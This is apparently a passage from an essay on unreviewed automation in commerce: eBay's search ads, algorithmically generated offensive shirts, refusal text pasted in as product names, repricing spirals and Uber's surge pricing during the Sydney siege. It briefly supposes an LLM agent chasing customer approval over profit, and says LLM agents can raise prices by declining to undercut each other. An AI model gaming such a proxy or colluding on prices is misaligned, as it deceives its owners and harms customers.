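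Search Engine Land quoted a different objection from Matt Ackley, who had overseen an earlier pause in eBay's Google ads. He argued that a new customer may keep buying for years, so part of that later value belongs to the ad that brought the customer in. The experiment measured only short-term returns, so it can't rule this out. But Ackley also said that a company of eBay's size had fewer Americans left to win over, so more of its search advertising went to keeping existing customers. The experiment found something close to this.

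Reuters (2013) quoted a Google spokesman as saying that the company's own studies had found more than 89% of clicks on search ads to be "incremental", meaning that the ads had produced extra visits. eBay's results contradict this less than they seem to. When eBay stopped its ads on searches that did not name it, sales recovered even though over half of the lost clicks never came back. People often go between Google and eBay several times while shopping, so a lost click need not mean a lost purchase. Extra clicks are therefore also a proxy for sales, even when an experiment counts them correctly.

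Experiments at other companies limit how far eBay's result applies. *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* (Coviello, Gneezy and Götte, 2017) reports a test at Edmunds.com, a car information site much smaller than eBay. The researchers stopped ads on searches for the company's name in 105 of the 210 US markets, and more than half of the paid traffic disappeared. In markets that had relied heavily on these ads, the loss was about 72%, according to VoxEU's *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*. The researchers thought the missing visitors had probably gone to competitors bidding on the word "Edmunds". They measured visits, so the effect on revenue is less certain.

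Other evidence suggests that competitors matter. In *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, Simonov and Hill (2018) used random changes that Microsoft's search engine Bing had made to the ads on searches for 1,459 brands. Competitors took 1–3% of the searches when the brand's own ad was at the top, but 6–20% when it was not (6–15% in the published version, Simonov and Hill, 2021). When competitors held the top position, 42.6% of the people who clicked on their ads returned to Bing within 30 seconds.

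Defending a brand name also costs more than it appears to. Citing earlier research, Simonov and Hill put the cost of each additional visit at $0.60 to $1.03, while the brands paid $0.23 per click. The ads may still be worth buying for a company whose competitors bid on its name, but probably not for a famous company without such competitors, and a last-click report can look excellent in both cases.

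### Years of spending without an accident

eBay had an early hint of the problem in June 2007, when it stopped its US ads on Google for 10 days during a quarrel between the companies. A spokesman told Konrad (2007), of the Associated Press, that eBay had turned out to be less dependent on the ads than some people thought. eBay's chief executive, Meg Whitman, said that the pause had "no impact on the financials of the quarter", in a remark quoted by Lashinsky (2007), in *Blasphemy at eBay*. It was a poor experiment, since eBay had no comparison group and bought more ads from Google's competitors in the meantime. eBay went back to Google, though it said it would spend significantly less there. Nearly five years passed before it began the tests of 2012.

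During those years, no visible problem forced anyone to look again. A reviewer could have read every ad and checked every credited sale without finding a mistake, because the sales were real and each had followed a click on an ad.

This kind of failure differs from the offensive ad because people judge the software by the same misleading number it is set to increase. An LLM agent that pursued customers' approval at the expense of profit could fail in the same way. To detect the problem, someone has to stop the software from acting in some cases and measure the result the owner cares about.

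Few companies seem to have run their own experiments even after eBay's result became public. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, followed advertisers on Bing before and after the news broke in March 2013. Among 395 companies that, like eBay, rarely had competitors bidding on their names, about 11% stopped advertising on their own names, relative to companies that often had such competitors. Rao and Simonov found no increase in the sudden stops and starts that an experiment would produce.

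Over 70% of the 395 companies had sharply raised or cut these ads at least once in the five years of data, so they could have estimated what the ads did without a new experiment. The estimated effects were mostly small, but companies with small effects were no more likely to stop advertising later. Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers had little reason to investigate, because an experiment might expose past waste and shrink their budgets.

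*Beyond Last-Click* (2025) still describes last-click attribution as the industry default. Google's default is now "data-driven" attribution, which uses an advertiser's past results to divide credit among the ads a buyer encountered. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* explains that its automated bidding uses this attribution data to set bids and keeps learning as more sales come in. Dividing the credit is an improvement when a buyer has clicked on several ads, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the buyer would have come without any of them.

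Li and colleagues treat simplified data-driven methods as having the same weakness as last-click ones, because both assign credit from the paths that users happened to take. At TikTok, paid ads were consistently credited with more new users than experiments indicated they had brought in. The researchers now use occasional experiments to correct the daily figures. After TikTok used those corrections to help adjust its budgets, the share of credited users whom the ads had not brought in fell by about 15 percentage points. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The experiments are slow and expensive, so TikTok has to estimate the correction for most days and channels.

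## Merchandise and listings generated without review

The waste in eBay's advertising stayed hidden because every ad and every credited sale looked normal. A company called Solid Gold Bomb listed plainly offensive shirts on Amazon, but they stayed on sale for a year because hardly anyone had read them.

Michael Fowler ran the company from Melbourne, with five workers in Worcester, Massachusetts. He had about 1,000 designs until 2011, when he began generating slogans with a program. He called it "a numbers game." The program took the catalogue past 10 million designs, according to CNNMoney (2013), with every shirt printed on demand.

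Having so many designs helped the company in two ways. WTVR's *Controversial T-shirt destroys business* (2013) credits the size of the catalogue with lifting the company to the top of Amazon's search results. Popular Science's *"Keep Calm And Rape," Plus 5 More Awful/Offensive/Hilarious Algorithm-Created Shirts* pointed out that such a company can survive on one or two hits, or on several thousand shirts that each sell once or twice, so its program doesn't have to produce good slogans most of the time. Few designers would bother to draw a shirt for a market as small as mothers who listen to Iron Maiden and were born in August, but The Hustle describes one from an unnamed seller. A woman who fitted all three descriptions saw it on Facebook and bought it.

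### From a verb list to a catalogue

Early in 2012, Fowler heard that a British company was trying to trademark "Keep Calm and Carry On", the slogan of a British wartime poster. He responded with a large range of parodies. His later apology, reprinted in Junkee's *These 'Keep Calm And Hit Her' T-Shirts Aren't Going Over Well*, explains most of the process. Pete Ashton's reconstruction, which Boing Boing published, was partly guesswork but fills in the rest:

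1. The script started each slogan with "Keep Calm and".
2. It added a verb from a list of slightly more than 700.
3. It finished with one of 16 endings, such as "On", "Off", "Him" or "Her".
4. It laid out the words to look like the original poster.
5. It put the result on a picture of a T-shirt.
6. It made up the product details from the slogan and sent the listing to Amazon, probably with a standard description.
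7. It went back to the verb list and started again.

If every verb went with every ending, 700 verbs and 16 endings would make 11,200 slogans. Each slogan could appear on shirts of several styles, colours and sizes. Five styles, ten colours and six sizes (invented figures) would make 3.36 million products. Fowler put the real number of combinations "well into the millions" and used a group of rented computers to produce them.

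Ashton counted 529,493 Solid Gold Bomb clothing items on Amazon at the time of the scandal. The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pulls 'Rape On' Shirts* (2013) put the number at more than 540,000. Both counts cover everything the company listed there, not just the "Keep Calm" shirts.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. One bad verb could spoil 16 slogans and, with the invented figures above, 4,800 products. But the verb would be only one entry in a list of 700, where someone could have found and deleted it before the script ran.

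### What Fowler checked

Fowler wrote in his apology that he had started with 202,000 words, cut them to about 1,100 and finally used just over 700. He said he made the last cut because some words were too long and he wanted the shirts to look like the original poster. He didn't explain the much larger first cut. He may have made it by hand, or he may have used software to keep only the words on a list of common verbs, since he mentioned taking verb lists from educational websites.

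Junkee assumed somebody had chosen the words and asked why that person had kept "rape". Fowler told CNNMoney that he had imported the 700 verbs all at once and had not gone over them carefully. If that is true, the list was checked for length and appearance, but no one had to think about what the words meant.

The company's first public statement made the job of checking sound much bigger than it was. The company said the script had run against "hundreds of thousands of dictionary words", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Amazon Blocks The Sale of Gross, Auto-Generated "Keep Calm and Rape Her" Shirts*, but at five seconds per word, one person could have read the final list of verbs in about an hour. The company also attributed the script to "only one member of our staff", who turned out to be the founder.

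### Why checking the words is not enough

Someone who spent an hour reviewing the verb list would have removed "rape", which would have prevented the slogans that caused the most anger. They might not have removed "hit", "punch" or "knife". A shop that sells sports shirts has good reasons to keep "hit" and "punch", and "hit" becomes a call to violence only when the next word is "her". Fowler acknowledged both problems when he wrote that certain words "both individually and in combination were or became offensive".

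He gave "Dream On" and "Dance Off" as examples of good results, and told CNNMoney that he had imagined "Nurse On". Someone who reads a list of verbs with "On" in mind will approve nearly all of them. To find the bad slogans, the reader has to try each verb with "Her", "Him" and the other endings too.

Popular Science found a shirt reading "I Love Motionless Girls" on Idakoos, another clothing site that generated its slogans. No sensible blocklist would contain "love", "motionless" or "girls", and a person approving the words one by one would have had no reason to reject any of them. As with eBay's "Low Priced Women", the problem arose only when the words were combined.

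A rule about word pairs would work better than a list of banned words. Fowler could have marked the verbs that describe hurting someone and programmed the script never to put "him", "her", "them" or "us" after those verbs. That would have stopped "Hit Her" while leaving "hit" available for other slogans. But it would have let through "Keep Calm and Grope On", which was also on sale, because that slogan has no pronoun. Whoever writes such rules has to foresee every way a combination can go wrong.

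The alternative was to read the slogans themselves. Shirts in different colours and sizes carried the same slogan, so there were fewer slogans than listings. At five seconds each, reading all 11,200 slogans would have taken about two working days.

### Discovery and the "deletion queue"

Print on demand removed the usual chance to notice a bad design before it went on sale. A company that prints its stock in advance handles the shirts before selling them, but at Solid Gold Bomb, the first employee to see a design might be the one who printed it after a customer ordered it. Fowler wrote that he would have withdrawn the series at once if any of the offensive shirts had sold. That may well be true, but it means the company relied on a sale to trigger its first check.

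Someone browsing Amazon eventually found the shirts, and complaints peaked on Saturday, 2 March 2013. Morrison and Lock (2013) report in *'Keep Calm' rape T-shirts taken off site* that Amazon's British site removed the shirts about rape by mid-morning, after hundreds of complaints. A few hours after the removals began, "Keep Calm and Hit Her" still appeared to be on sale for £14.99 to £16.99. At noon, according to The Herald, the site listed 8,425 of the company's T-shirts, including "knife her" and "grope a lot". The offensive ones were gone by the afternoon, though NZ Herald reported that shirts remained on sale in Germany.

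Amazon first took down the slogans that people had complained about and left up others from the same script. A complaint about one shirt was evidence about the whole series, but it took further complaints to get the rest removed.

Solid Gold Bomb also had trouble finding the offensive items. Its first statement said that any still remaining were "certainly in the deletion queue". But someone would have had to identify those items before queueing only them for deletion, and nobody had done that work a year earlier. Fowler soon gave up on sorting the designs and began deleting the entire parody series. Junkee found 41 pages of "Keep Calm" designs on Amazon, which the company was still deleting when the article was published.

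Fowler cancelled and refunded 20 orders that had just come in. Amazon shut down his accounts, and he feared it would not pay him $40,000 for shirts already sold. Orders fell from a typical 800 to three that weekend.

Amazon let the company back after three weeks but, according to Fowler, erased its sales history, which pushed its products down the search results. WTVR reports that orders fell from 400 a day to 100. The Hustle says the company sold 800 shirts a day before the scandal, but it may have misread the weekend total. Fowler dismissed half of his employees and put in $35,000 of his own money. Shipping problems finally closed the weakened company in June 2013, and he expected to owe $125,000.

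These losses were far larger than the cost of an hour's reading, so the check would have been worthwhile even if Fowler had cared only about his own business. He skipped it because he apparently thought there was almost no chance of a bad slogan, and he had never looked at enough of the output to learn otherwise.

According to The Hustle, Fowler later returned to selling T-shirts and still generates millions of phrases, but he now takes words only from lists of popular names. This is a sensible fix because a first name is likely to be harmless in a template written for first names, whereas a verb can change the meaning of the whole sentence.

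### Whether the automation was an excuse

Many people did not believe Fowler's explanation. Ms. Magazine called it a "lame algorithmically generated excuse" and could not believe that nobody in the company was responsible for quality control. Junkee asked why there seemed to be shirts about hitting "her" but not "him", which would suggest that a person had chosen the victims. It also found that the company was still selling a shirt that said "no fat chicks", although Fowler had claimed that the company never intended to sell even jokes in poor taste.

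The evidence about "him" is mixed. Gizmodo lists a version of the worst slogan with "Him", and Fowler's apology names "Him" among the endings, but a commenter on Boing Boing said there was a "love her" shirt and no "love him" shirt. Either way, a list of 16 endings is short enough that someone probably chose them, so human choices affected which slogans were possible.

The slogans are better evidence that a script generated the designs. Popular Science quotes one that reads "Keep Calm And Rape Off", which doesn't work even as a cruel joke. A person writing offensive shirts on purpose would have little reason to include it, but a script that adds "Off" to every verb would produce it automatically. It is also easy to believe that a company with a handful of employees and millions of designs had no quality control.

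Fowler was probably telling the truth about how the slogans came about. The sceptics were still right that this didn't excuse him, because he chose to publish the slogans without reading them. The "no fat chicks" shirt makes his general claims about the company's taste less credible, but it is only weak evidence that he knew about these slogans.

The trade site ChannelX (2013) defended Amazon, arguing that a marketplace can hardly vet every item. It said one could expect at most a keyword filter and quick removal of anything offensive once it was found. A keyword filter would have caught "rape", but Amazon would have needed a filter that checked phrases to catch "hit her".

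### Pictures in the wrong place

Unreviewed listings can also pair a product with an unsuitable picture. In 2017, people noticed that an Amazon seller called my-handy-design was offering phone cases decorated with photographs of medical problems and household objects. Digital Trends found cases showing an "ingrown toenail with dressing", polystyrene wall insulation and an "adult diaper worn by an old man with a crutch".

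The seller was a German company, ToasterNet, as OMR found in *This is the German company behind the nightmarish phone cases on Amazon*. Some press reports indexed in the AI Incident Database wrongly described the seller as a bot, and one said that Amazon had created it. ToasterNet's managing director, Tobias Hartmann, said that the listings "were created automatically" and that he hadn't heard about the uproar.

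ToasterNet had access to 40 million pictures through Fotolia, which licensed stock photographs. It listed about 30,000 of them as phone cases and paid for a picture only when a customer ordered a case with that picture on it. Digital Trends guessed that the software had taken the product names from the photographs' descriptions, which would explain why the names were so accurate and unappealing.

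A medical website might need a stock photograph of an ingrown toenail, but ToasterNet's method treated every picture that somebody might license as one that somebody might want on a phone. The cost of buying pictures in advance would have forced ToasterNet to choose among them. It paid only after receiving an order, so it didn't face that pressure, and neither did Fowler, whose shirts were printed on demand.

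The cases were mostly funny, and few sold. The seller had only seven comments when they were taken down. In December 2019, similar listings caused distress when the museum at the former Auschwitz concentration camp found Amazon selling Christmas ornaments and a bottle opener with pictures of the camp.

The evidence that software generated the Auschwitz ornaments is circumstantial. The Forward's *Did A Bot Generate Those Auschwitz Ornaments On Amazon?* (2019) found that the seller, Fcheng, had dozens of similar products showing landmarks and tourist destinations. Other ornaments on Amazon showed the border zone between North and South Korea, a memorial to enslaved people in Senegal and a small athletics stadium in Chile. More than two million people visited Auschwitz in 2018, so a list of popular destinations could easily include it. Cheddar suggested that software matched such a list with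 pictures of local landmarks. The museum's press officer, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Amazon pulls Auschwitz Christmas decorations from site* (2019), also blamed "image-grabbing software", though he considered the incident rather isolated.

The product description supports the same conclusion. It called the ornament "the ideal city souvenir to commemorate and share the cities you have visited", as Hanrahan (2019) reported in *Amazon pulls Auschwitz death camp 'ornaments' after online outrage*. That wording would suit a souvenir of Venice, but like eBay's "Low Prices", it is appropriate only when paired with something people enjoy.

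Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the e-commerce research company Marketplace Pulse, told Cheddar that the products had been on sale for months. He thought Amazon's image filter lacked the context to recognise the problem and that it took an expert, the museum, to spot it. That may be true of the pictures, some of which showed only a railway line or a path beside barbed wire. But the product's name included the words "Auschwitz War Camp Prison Christmas Ornament", which anyone could have understood.

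A filter for the word "Auschwitz" would have caught the ornament, but also histories and survivors' memoirs. Amazon needed to detect the word in the name of a Christmas decoration. Its written rules also fit the case poorly. The Jakarta Post quotes bans on products that "promote, incite or glorify hatred" and on listings that graphically portray violence, and a photograph of a railway line arguably does neither. Amazon still removed the products within a day of the museum's complaint.

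People also design such products. Seven months earlier, the museum had found a miniskirt, a bag and a pillow with pictures of Auschwitz on Redbubble, a marketplace where independent artists sell their designs. *Mini Skirt With Auschwitz Images Pulled From E-Commerce Site After Backlash* (Stampler, 2019) reports that Redbubble received tens of thousands of images a day and did not check them all before they went on sale. Employees and software scanned the site daily for such material. Shortly after Redbubble announced that it had removed the products, the museum found a shirt on the site with a character called "Dr. Holocaust".

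Redbubble had a similar problem to Amazon even though people had uploaded the designs, so the volume of unchecked products seems to matter more than whether a script made them. Human designers with time to think have made similar mistakes. Stampler mentions a striped shirt with a star that the fashion company Zara sold in 2014, which resembled a concentration camp uniform. Human review can therefore miss offensive products, but it gives a company a chance to catch them before customers see them.

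### Refusal messages as product names

Fcheng's product names were long strings of search terms, such as "Christmas Ceramic Ornament Tree Decor City Travel Souvenir". An LLM can turn the same information into readable text, and sellers began using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to do this. In January 2024, people found Amazon products, including ordinary furniture, whose names were refusal messages from ChatGPT. One name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request" and then cited OpenAI's policy.

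The sellers did not publish their methods, but a simple script could have produced these names:

1. It takes a product's details from a supplier's spreadsheet.
2. It inserts them into a standard request for a product name and sends the request to the LLM.
3. The LLM usually replies with a name, but something in the request, such as another company's trademark, leads it to refuse.
4. The script copies the reply into the field for the product's name.
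5. It uploads the listing to the marketplace.

A programmer would normally write such a script to stop if it received an error. But a refusal in ordinary language can reach the script in the same form as a successful answer. Unless the programmer has planned for refusals, the script cannot distinguish "oak chest of drawers" from an apology, because both are text in the place where the name should be. A person who pasted in hundreds of replies without reading them would get the same result.

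Fowler's script at Solid Gold Bomb could not detect a bad slogan. In the 2024 cases, the LLM had declined the request, rightly or wrongly, and the seller's process published the refusal as if it were the answer. Facebook and Google had made a similar mistake with phrases that their own software had labelled correctly. A more capable system helps only if the next step in the process can act on its refusals or warnings.

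The names also show how little checking took place. A seller who had glanced at the finished page would have seen the apology at the top. Whatever checks Amazon had did not stop a product name that failed to identify a product. Amazon removed listings after journalists drew attention to them.

This mistake is easy to prevent. A seller or marketplace can hold back any product name that contains "OpenAI" or "I cannot fulfill". A blocklist works well here because these phrases, unlike "hit" or "Auschwitz", have almost no legitimate use in a product name. But it would not catch an LLM that described a pine table as oak. That name would look normal to shoppers too, so we can't tell from the refusals people noticed how many other generated listings were wrong.

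LLMs have since taken on more of the work, and a shop run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used an agent to make merchandise. Unlike a simple script, such an agent can read a refusal and try again. It would still have to check the finished listing to find a mistake that arose after it wrote the text.

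## Pricing rules without limits or context

Software can check a price more easily than a slogan, because one line of code can compare a number with a limit. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using repricing software that apparently lacked this check, and their automatic price changes together raised the price of a biology book to $23,698,655.93.

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 work on how fruit flies develop, which was by then out of print. A researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, had looked for a spare copy on Amazon. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91. Eisen first suspected a joke by a bored graduate student. But both sellers of the new copies were well established, one with more than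 8,000 customer ratings in the previous year and the other with more than 125,000, so he kept reloading the page until he worked out what their software was doing.

### How the price multiplied

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook's software noticed the change and set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

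0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Both prices rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. When Eisen's laboratory found the book, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011). Ten rounds later, the rules give

$2,198,177.95 × 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ $23.7 million

Without rounding the daily multiplier, the answer comes within $50 of the peak that Eisen recorded.

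| Rounds completed | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The prices Eisen saw on his second visit also fit these rules. Both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, with less than $5,000 between them. The rules produce those prices in the second round, after profnath has changed its price and before bordeebook has responded.

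More generally, if one seller sets its price at *a* times its rival's, and the rival sets its own at *b* times the first seller's, a price that starts at P becomes P × (ab)ⁿ after n rounds. The price rises without limit if *ab* is greater than 1, falls towards zero if it is less than 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. With bordeebook adding 27%, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% for prices to fall, but it was undercutting by less than 0.2%.

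The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long the spiral had gone unnoticed. If bordeebook's price started at around $135, its price after the episode ended, it would have taken 41 daily rounds to reach the $2.2 million that the laboratory found. The sellers may therefore have had about six weeks to notice the error.

### Why each rule made sense alone

Profnath's rule kept its price just below a rival's, presumably because it had a copy to sell and wanted to be the cheapest. If the rival charged $10.00, profnath would charge $9.98.

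It is harder to see why a seller would deliberately charge more than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book, but had seen someone else's copy and listed one too, planning to buy that copy if an order came in. It would then have had to charge enough to cover the purchase and still make a profit, which would explain why the markup was as large as 27%. He thought it less likely that bordeebook was relying on its excellent ratings, though some buyers will pay a little more to a seller they trust.

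Either rule would have been harmless against a seller whose price stayed still. Against a fixed price of $100, bordeebook would have settled at $127.06 and profnath at $99.83. Each seller used the other's price as evidence of what the book was worth, but the other had set that price by multiplying the first seller's price from the day before by a constant. Used copies on the same page started at $35.54 and were better evidence, but neither rule seems to have taken them into account.

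Someone could have approved each pricing rule separately, as with eBay's template and its keyword list. But the two rules belonged to competitors, so nobody could have reviewed them together. LLM agents can also push each other's prices up, though they do it by declining to undercut each other rather than by blindly multiplying each other's prices.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath dropped its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Somebody at profnath had probably noticed the problem, while bordeebook's rule was still running. About a week later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that profnath was no longer competing and bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy. A larger bookseller had a copy in better condition for $197.67.

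Eisen doubted this was the only such spiral, and he and his friends immediately began thinking about how to exploit pricing rules they could predict to the fifth digit. At least one seller seems to have exploited rivals' pricing rules by lowering prices. A ChannelX reader described a caller to a radio programme who cut prices so that rivals' repricers would follow, then raised them again once the rivals had sold out at poor margins.

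### Goods for a penny

Probably no one bought the fly book for $23 million, so its sellers lost little more than a few weeks of possible sales. A price that is far too low does more damage, because customers rush to buy before anyone corrects it.

Between about 7pm and 8pm on Friday, 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a repricing tool from a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, cut the prices of its users' goods on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p. *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* (Neate, 2014) describes how a competitor telephoned Martin Le Corre, a toy seller, to ask if he knew that all his listings were at a penny. By the end of the hour he had 1,600 orders. A baby clothing company quoted in Derry Daily's *DERRY COMPANY IN MORE TROUBLE OVER 1P AMAZON PRICING ERROR* (2014) was getting 30 to 40 orders a minute.

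The software sent wrong prices for an hour, and correcting them took longer. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) quotes the company's emails to its customers from that night. At 9.33pm the company was still looking for the cause, and at 11.08pm it was still restoring the original prices.

Many sellers also had no chance to catch the orders because they used Fulfilment by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores and ships a seller's stock. Amazon kept dispatching their goods at 1p. One seller commented on ChannelX (2014) that their own packers check every order, including its price, and would have stopped these. That seller had noticed a wrong sale by luck and quickly set the affected stock to zero. Losses fell mostly on sellers whose goods had already shipped.

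### Conflicting accounts of the cause

RepricerExpress never gave an official explanation, according to the marketing agency Tinuiti. RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said only that a problem had "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon". Other people gave conflicting explanations.

Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes the penny prices to a self-reinforcing repricing loop. This would be the fly book in reverse, with a daily multiplier below 1. The website-testing company thinktribe suggested a similar cause in *What can be learnt from Amazon’s website price glitch*, but its writer admitted to not knowing the cause and to only imagining how two shops might keep undercutting each other.

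Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing* points to a different fault. RepricerExpress was supposed never to go below a seller's minimum price, but "somehow, this safeguard was ignored". *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas* (Ben-David, 2014), a post on the website of its competitor Feedvisor, says that this kind of error happens only when a repricer has no countermeasures against it, which implies that RepricerExpress had none.

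In a letter to customers that a ChannelX reader copied out, one seller blamed a "pricing error by amazon" and threatened to recharge their cards. But RepricerExpress had asked Amazon to acknowledge that RepricerExpress's software was at fault.

The loop and the failed safeguard could both have happened. Sellers undercutting one another should stop when one reaches its minimum price, so the loop in Fortune's account would bring prices down to a penny only if the minimums were missing or had stopped working.

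A loop would also have had to be very fast. If two sellers took turns undercutting each other by 1%, each round would multiply the price by 0.9801. A £10 toy would need 344 rounds to reach 1p, or about one round every ten seconds for an hour. Undercutting by 10% would take 33 rounds, which is more plausible, but it would be a reckless way to price toys. Every affected product would also have needed a rival with a similar rule, and Le Corre heard that 300 of his product lines had fallen at once.

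A better explanation seems to be that a batch of bad prices skipped the check against sellers' minimums, though this doesn't easily explain some details either. One buyer got 95 of Le Corre's board games at 99p each instead of £12.99, so the software didn't simply set every price to 1p. The seller who caught the problem by luck said it had affected only part of the stock, mainly on Amazon's German site. Without an explanation from RepricerExpress, the cause remains uncertain.

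The scale is also uncertain. The largest figure comes from Feedvisor, which told Business Insider that up to 75 million items and about 2,000 sellers were affected (*Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*, 2014). Feedvisor was a competitor that stood to win customers from the failure, and a day earlier it had written of "hundreds" of sellers. The later figures imply an average of 37,500 items per seller. That is possible, since some Amazon merchants list millions of products, but most reports put the number of items in the thousands, which is the safer description.

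### Where to put a price limit

Both RepricerExpress and Feedvisor promised that this could not happen. RepricerExpress had advertised its service as "risk free and safe in every way". Feedvisor's post, written two days after the failure, said that its own customers were "100% protected" and described the checks:

1. Before repricing an item, the software compares the seller's lowest and highest prices with what the item cost. If a limit is missing or makes no sense, it alerts the seller and leaves the price alone.
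2. It calculates a new price. If that falls outside the limits, it uses the nearest price inside them.
3. Just before publishing, it checks the limits again in case the seller has changed them.
4. It alerts the seller if the limits themselves look out of date.

The procedure is sensible, and its first step would catch a minimum price that a seller had typed as 1p. But all four checks run inside the repricer. If RepricerExpress did have a working minimum until that Friday, whatever went wrong with its prices also got past its limits. The same could happen to anyone whose only price limits are inside the repricer.

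Amazon was in a better position to stop a bad price, because its checks did not depend on the repricer. It already had rules for detecting suspicious prices, but sellers could opt out of all of them. Just before the failure, Amazon told British sellers that the opt-out would end on 14 January 2015, in a notice quoted in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*. Sellers would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would take down any listing whose price looked like an error under its default rules. RepricerExpress urged its customers to leave Amazon's price alerts switched on.

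Practical Ecommerce suggested Amazon might go further and forbid repricers to change the new fields, so that only the seller could change a limit. This would prevent faulty software from lowering the minimum along with the price. But a ChannelX reader pointed out that someone with thousands of listings would take weeks to set a minimum on each, unless they could upload the limits in bulk.

The 2014 failure had a precedent in the summer of 2012, when another repricer sold goods for a penny. The earlier failure lasted 15 minutes and reportedly affected about 100 merchants.

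### Fares during the Sydney siege

A repricer with good limits can still set a price that people find outrageous. On Monday, 15 December 2014, three days after the penny sales, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Police closed the surrounding streets, and many people in the business district tried to leave at the same time.

Uber's surge pricing multiplies the standard fare when riders outnumber the available drivers, and riders must accept the higher price before the app sends their request to drivers. During the hostage siege in Sydney, the algorithm responded "as designed", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Uber jacked up prices during Sydney hostage crisis*. Bajekal reported in Time that fares rose to four times the usual rate, with a minimum of A$100 (about US$82). One person got an estimate of A$145 to A$184 for a trip to the airport. The app also showed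 a ready-made message better suited to an ordinary busy night, "Demand is off the charts", which KQED called cheerful.

The Australian news site Crikey gives the clearest timeline. At 1.35pm, more than three hours into the siege, Uber's Sydney office tweeted that everyone was concerned and that fares had gone up to bring more drivers into the area. About 50 minutes later, around four hours after the siege began, the company offered free rides out of the district instead. Riders may have faced the surge for less than four hours, since Uber said only that it had started that morning.

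CNN (2014) reported that Uber would refund riders up to A$200. A week later, Curran (2014) said in *An Apology*, a statement on Uber's website, that the company had refunded all the higher fares in full and had charged nobody to leave the district that day.

Unlike the software, the person who wrote the tweet knew about the gunman, yet that person explained the surge and left it running. In its apology, Uber described this as a choice: "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision." So for the last 50 minutes, fares were high because people at Uber believed the usual argument for surge pricing still applied.

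### The economists' defence

Many economists support that argument. City AM's *78 per cent of economists agree that Uber’s price hikes are good* reports a poll of leading economists on whether surge pricing raises consumer welfare. The statement they judged, published by the Kent Clark Center, lists three ways surge pricing might do this: bringing out more drivers, directing cars to the people who want them most, and reducing time spent searching and queuing.

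*The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two busy nights in New York. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko, an academic who had also worked on eBay's advertising experiments, had access to Uber's data but received no payment from the company.

After a sold-out Ariana Grande concert ended at Madison Square Garden on 21 March 2015, up to four times as many people as usual opened the Uber app nearby. Fares rose to between 1.2 and 1.8 times the normal level for 35 of the next 75 minutes, and the number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice its earlier level. Some riders saw the price and made other plans. Those who still requested a car waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a trip did not fall.

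The other night was New Year's Eve, when a technical fault switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes from 1.24am. Fares dropped from 2.7 times the standard rate to the standard rate. The first riders took all the cars, and the expected wait rose to eight minutes. According to the study's abstract, 25% of requests went unfulfilled, but Business Insider's *These elegant charts show why Uber's hated surge pricing* puts the share that were fulfilled at under 20%, based on its interpretation of the study's chart. The second figure fits the text better, since Hall and colleagues write that most riders "were left without a ride at all".

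The accidental shutdown is useful evidence because it happened when demand was certainly high. The concert is weaker evidence because, as Hall and colleagues say, drivers may have known when it would end and gone there anyway.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing* (Castillo, 2025) uses Uber data to model riders and drivers across a city, and compares surge pricing with a uniform fare level chosen by Uber. Surge pricing made riders at every income level better off, with a total gain of 3.57% of gross revenue. Drivers lost 0.98% and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50%. These results suggest that surge pricing is not simply a way for Uber to take more from its customers.

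But these are averages, and an emergency differs from a concert. Drivers can't plan for a siege, and they may not want to drive towards one or be able to get past the police. If few extra drivers come, the main effect of the higher fare is to allocate the existing cars to people who can pay A$100, and they may not be the people in most danger. Several economists in the polls had related reservations. Joseph Altonji endorsed price responses to *predictable* surges such as New Year. Darrell Duffie called the case basic microeconomics, "assuming no serious externalities", meaning no large effects on people outside the transaction. In a related poll by the Kent Clark Center, Richard Thaler sided with Uber but warned it to be careful with surge pricing in emergencies.

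Turning off surge pricing isn't an obvious answer either, because riders may then be unable to get a car, as happened on New Year's Eve. A company could instead pay drivers the higher rate and charge riders the normal one. This would preserve the incentive to drive, but it would cost the company money and leave more people competing for each car.

### A cap for emergencies

Five months before the siege, Uber had agreed to limit emergency fares in New York, where it had angered people by raising prices after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, could use a state law against the company. New York passed the law in the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were rising. It forbids "unconscionably excessive prices" for essential goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market, which can include storms, power cuts, strikes and civil disorder.

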